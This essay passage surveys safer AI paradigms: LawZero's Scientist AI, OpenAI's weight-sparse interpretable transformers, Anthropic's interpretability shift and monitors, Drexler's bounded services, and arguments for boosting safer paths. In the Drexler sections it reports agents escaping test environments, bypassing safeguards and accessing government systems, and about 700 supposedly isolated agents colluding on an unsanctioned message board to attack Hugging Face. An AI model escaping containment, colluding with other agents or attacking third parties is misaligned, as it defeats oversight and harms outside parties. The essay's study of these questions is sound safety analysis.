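The estimate should take several explanations of the evidence into account. Suppose an agent wants to delete some files. The evidence makes it 90% likely that they are spare copies, in which case deleting them has a 0.1% chance of doing harm. But there is a 10% chance that a hospital's software still uses them, and then the chance of harm is 30%. The overall risk is:

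```
0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.1%
```

With a threshold of 1%, the system would block the deletion. A system that considered only the likeliest explanation would allow it.

Real problems have too many possible explanations to list. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an approach of Bengio's in which a neural network learns to produce explanations in proportion to their probability. The approach mainly changes the training objective, and LawZero can use the same kind of chips as everyone else. LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia has donated computing resources for the work.

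LawZero began in June 2025 with nearly $30 million and 15 researchers. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) lists the donors as Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. Bengio expected this money to last about 18 months. In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million more (LawZero, 2026). Part of it will pay for an office in Berlin and a computing partnership in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026).

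That is nearly three times the budget of Safeguarded AI, but only about one four-thousandth of the $895 billion that Anthropic has committed to future spending. If Scientist AI needed more computing power than the leading models to overtake them, this gap would rule out its success.

So far, LawZero has offered mostly arguments rather than demonstrations. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a paper by Bengio's team that gives a mathematical safety case for a predictor with no goals of its own. No one has yet shown that a real trained network meets the conditions this safety case assumes. LawZero was still working on the core components when Nvidia made its donation in July 2026, so nobody can say how far a complete Scientist AI would trail the leading models.

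A harder problem is that people can turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would most probably achieve some goal and carrying out the answer. Scientist AI would therefore have to stay under the control of careful people. Companies also want agents, because agents do work that customers will pay for. Using Scientist AI to check agents has the best chance of spreading, since nobody would have to give up an existing product, but it would supplement the present paradigm rather than replace it. The checker would also need to understand an action nearly as well as the agent that proposed it, which may be expensive.

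### Networks that people can read

Another group of researchers wants to keep the transformer but make its internal workings simple enough to understand. A neural network consists largely of weights, which set how strongly one part of the network affects another. In an ordinary transformer, nearly all the weights are nonzero, so each neuron connects to many others and often takes part in several unrelated calculations.

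In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and four colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights had to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. In a mixture-of-experts model like Kimi K3, by contrast, nearly all the weights inside each expert are nonzero.

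They then tested the models on 20 small tasks in Python code. One was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For this task the researchers found a circuit with 12 parts and nine connections, which works as follows:

1. An early layer contains one neuron that responds to any quotation mark, and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
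2. A later attention layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark.
3. It copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, and this determines which mark the model writes.

To check the explanation, they froze everything outside the circuit at its average value, and the model could still do the task. When they disabled only the circuit, the model did badly. Across the tasks, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model of similar ability.

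A second circuit provides better evidence that the researchers understood what they had found. It determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this error, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

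Gao and colleagues report that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an equally capable ordinary model. By comparison, a company that refused to use looped transformers might need two to ten times as much as one that used them. Gao and colleagues write that their models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". Better code could reduce the computing power needed, but they expect computing with scattered zeros to remain inefficient.

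A larger sparse model with the same number of nonzero weights is more capable and easier to read, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 56,000 times as many as a sparse model with 50 million. The researchers hope that future work will produce a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, but even the most capable of these would only match a system that OpenAI released in 2020.

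Later research has explained small models in more detail without making readable models much bigger. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many of the surviving weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field from November 2026, still listed the large amount of computing required and the limit of tens of millions of weights as unsolved problems.

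Sparse models may be more useful for studying ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate between their internal signals. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and passed the change through a bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. They suggest doing the same for a narrow but important behaviour such as deception, which would take much less work than explaining a whole model.

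### What Anthropic's change of priorities shows

Most interpretability research tries to explain ordinary networks after training, and Anthropic has one of the leading teams. On December 3, 2026, the team shifted its focus from explaining networks completely to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but that translating a model's internal activity into text was going better. Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that do this, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

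This is fairly strong evidence that nobody will soon understand an ordinary network as thoroughly as Gao and colleagues understood their quotation-mark circuit. It also strengthens the case for building readable networks, because the cheaper option of building first and explaining later has not worked out as hoped. The 18-month deadline weakens the evidence somewhat, because a team that expects very capable AI soon might drop a long project that it still thinks would eventually succeed.

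The change is little evidence of whether networks designed to be readable from the start would scale up, because Anthropic was studying models trained for performance, with nothing to keep their calculations separate. The evidence on scaling comes from the sparse transformers, and so far it is discouraging, mainly because they are expensive. If Anthropic's monitors keep improving, companies will also have less reason to pay for a readable design, much as Fil-C might let the owner of an old C program put off a rewrite.

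### Drexler's bounded services

K. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether anyone needed a general agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a particular kind of task, instead of the single mind with its own goals that studies of superintelligence had usually imagined. One of the services would be developing new ones, so the collection could grow to cover almost anything people wanted done.

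Drexler's example of a safe service is translation. A superhuman translator might need to know a lot about the world, but its task is still only to translate. For more complicated work, such as engineering design, some systems could propose plans while others looked for faults, and people would choose among the results. Developers could limit the information and resources each system received. He warned that bad actors could still misuse the services, and that someone could use them to build a dangerous agent.

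Drexler meant the plan as a forecast as well as a recommendation. He thought "AGI agents offer no compelling value", because customers want tasks done and a set of services could do them equally well. Ordinary commercial development would therefore lead towards the plan without a large research programme or donor.

Companies have instead built general models and sold them as agents. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, distinguishes leading AI from conventional tools by its ability to serve many purposes. It also reports that agents have broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. Drexler seems to have underestimated the convenience of training one model for everything. A company that has paid for such a model can offer a new service by writing new instructions.

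Some of Drexler's structure has survived inside this arrangement. When Claude translated Bun into Rust, for example, some copies wrote code and others reviewed it. Bounded services in this form keep up with the leading models because they run on them. But only the assignment is bounded, and the model can still do everything else it was trained to do, which gives up much of the safety Drexler had in mind.

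He also argued that collusion among AI systems is fragile and that developers can easily disrupt it. METR's August 2026 investigation of an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation is a reason not to rely on this. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Drexler said that some conditions make collusion easier, and a shared message board is presumably one of them. Developers may have to maintain the conditions that prevent collusion, and OpenAI may have failed to do so in this evaluation.

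### The case for boosting a safer path

The 2018 proposal to score paradigms and promote the best one has had several successors. One is Zach Stein-Perlman's *Which paths to powerful AI should be boosted?*, which distinguishes safety methods that developers can add to almost any AI from paths that are safer in themselves. Safer paths might include AI that copies a human brain, which he thinks will arrive too late, and agents built around language models, which might be safer than equally powerful models without that structure. He argues that developers should work on paths that are both safer and potentially competitive, and should publish that research in preference to other work so that competitors adopt it.

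He also repeats an argument whose source he couldn't remember. The argument is that if an unsafe path is in the lead, researchers should hurry to advance a safer one until it overtakes the unsafe one, because then even developers who don't care about safety will switch.

The quick spread of neural networks after 2012 and of reasoning models after o1 is good evidence for the claim about switching. In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research organisation FAR.AI, similarly argues that without widespread regulation, safety researchers should aim for techniques good enough that everyone wants them. His example is RLHF. No law requires companies to use it, but a company that didn't would be at a disadvantage.

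A nominally safer approach can become dominant while developers leave out the features that made it safer, as happened with language-model agents. Stein-Perlman quotes Paul Christiano's guess that better agents built from smaller language models would make the world safer at any given level of ability, because people could oversee them more easily and there would be less to gain from training on outcomes. Companies did build better agents, but they also kept building very large models and trained them on outcomes with reinforcement learning.

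### Whether a safer path can compete

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, suggested in 2025 that a safer alternative might not have to be the leading technology. If one were ready, a company that saw warning signs in its current models could switch to it, and so would find it easier to take the warnings seriously. He was open to anything from small changes to an entirely new theory, and wanted researchers to respond to each demonstration of unsafe behaviour by building a safer system that did better on the same test.

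Another participant was sceptical of steering away from the present paradigm because it "seems really hard to make this competitive enough", and preferred other approaches that seemed helpful and more likely to work. A third agreed and asked for a historical case in which humanity had deliberately moved to a much less competitive technology because it was safer.

People offered several possible precedents. Governments restricted leaded petrol, asbestos and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Chemists replaced unstable explosives with stable ones, although the stable ones were often better products as well. Solar power seemed to fit the question best, but the person who asked it doubted that subsidies had done much to make solar competitive.

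The examples suggest that law can push people towards a less competitive technology once the harm is well established. This is less helpful for AI, because the worst harms might come before there is enough evidence to justify a law. Rust is also of limited help as a precedent, since it spread by being competitive.

Demski replied that researchers at least know roughly what an AI experiment of a given size costs, so with a strong enough safety case they might raise the money. If an ordinary model cost $10 million to train, a sparse transformer of the same ability would need $1 billion to $10 billion of computing at the measured ratio, and each use by a customer would cost more by a similar factor. The same discussion included doubts that explicitly probabilistic methods would soon match huge opaque networks at predicting language. Failing to match them would be a problem for some versions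 of Scientist AI.

One more optimistic argument was that future AI systems could finish research that people had only started. On this view, even a plan that would take people decades is worth advancing now, because it gives those systems a direction that human researchers have chosen. ARIA acted on a similar expectation when it stopped funding machine learning and put the money into mathematical tools for more capable models to use. But this approach requires trusting AI systems built under the present paradigm to help replace it. Demski also objected that having a safer system almost ready to use is very different from having a few ideas that an AI could develop later.

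### Soares's objection

Developing a safer path might do harm even if that path could compete. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023) that research good enough to align an AI also makes it more capable. He expects trained networks to be full of coincidences and makeshift solutions. In his view, anyone who understands a network well enough to aim it properly will also see where it wastes computation or its parts interfere with each other, and somebody can then fix those faults. He thinks the first big gains in capability will come before the first big gains in alignment, so alignment would always lag behind.

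Research on replacing the present paradigm may also improve the models built within it. Gao and colleagues worked out how a model counts brackets and found a weakness that ordinary models share, which a developer could presumably train away. ARIA plans to give its tools away so that AI companies can use them to train better reasoners. Dalrymple calls this a "win-win" because a proof checker is much harder to fool than a set of tests, but Soares could cite it as an example of safety money paying for capability.

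Soares's prediction about the order of the gains has less support. Researchers immediately learned something about safety methods from the bracket circuit, and nobody has reported that similar work greatly improved a leading model. Weight sparsity made networks easier to understand but far less efficient, whereas someone worried about capabilities would fear a gain in efficiency. His argument applies better to research on the strongest existing models than to work on building small, readable ones.

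A commenter on Soares's post also objected that control often depends on capability. The Wright brothers first worked on making gliders fly well, and solved steering once they had one good enough to test it on. If AI is similar, holding back development until someone has a theory of alignment would delay the theory too. Soares would answer that, unlike a glider crash, the first serious failure of a superintelligence might end the project for everyone.

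Soares also argues that governments would struggle to choose the safer path, because several companies and research groups will each claim to have one and officials won't be able to tell which claims are true. Memory safety was easier to judge, because an official could at least look up whether a language checks array bounds. Soares concludes that people should stop building more powerful AI entirely and look for another route to a good future, such as uploading human minds to computers. His position is close to that of the participant in the 2022 discussion who thought that "not writing in C" meant not building AGI.
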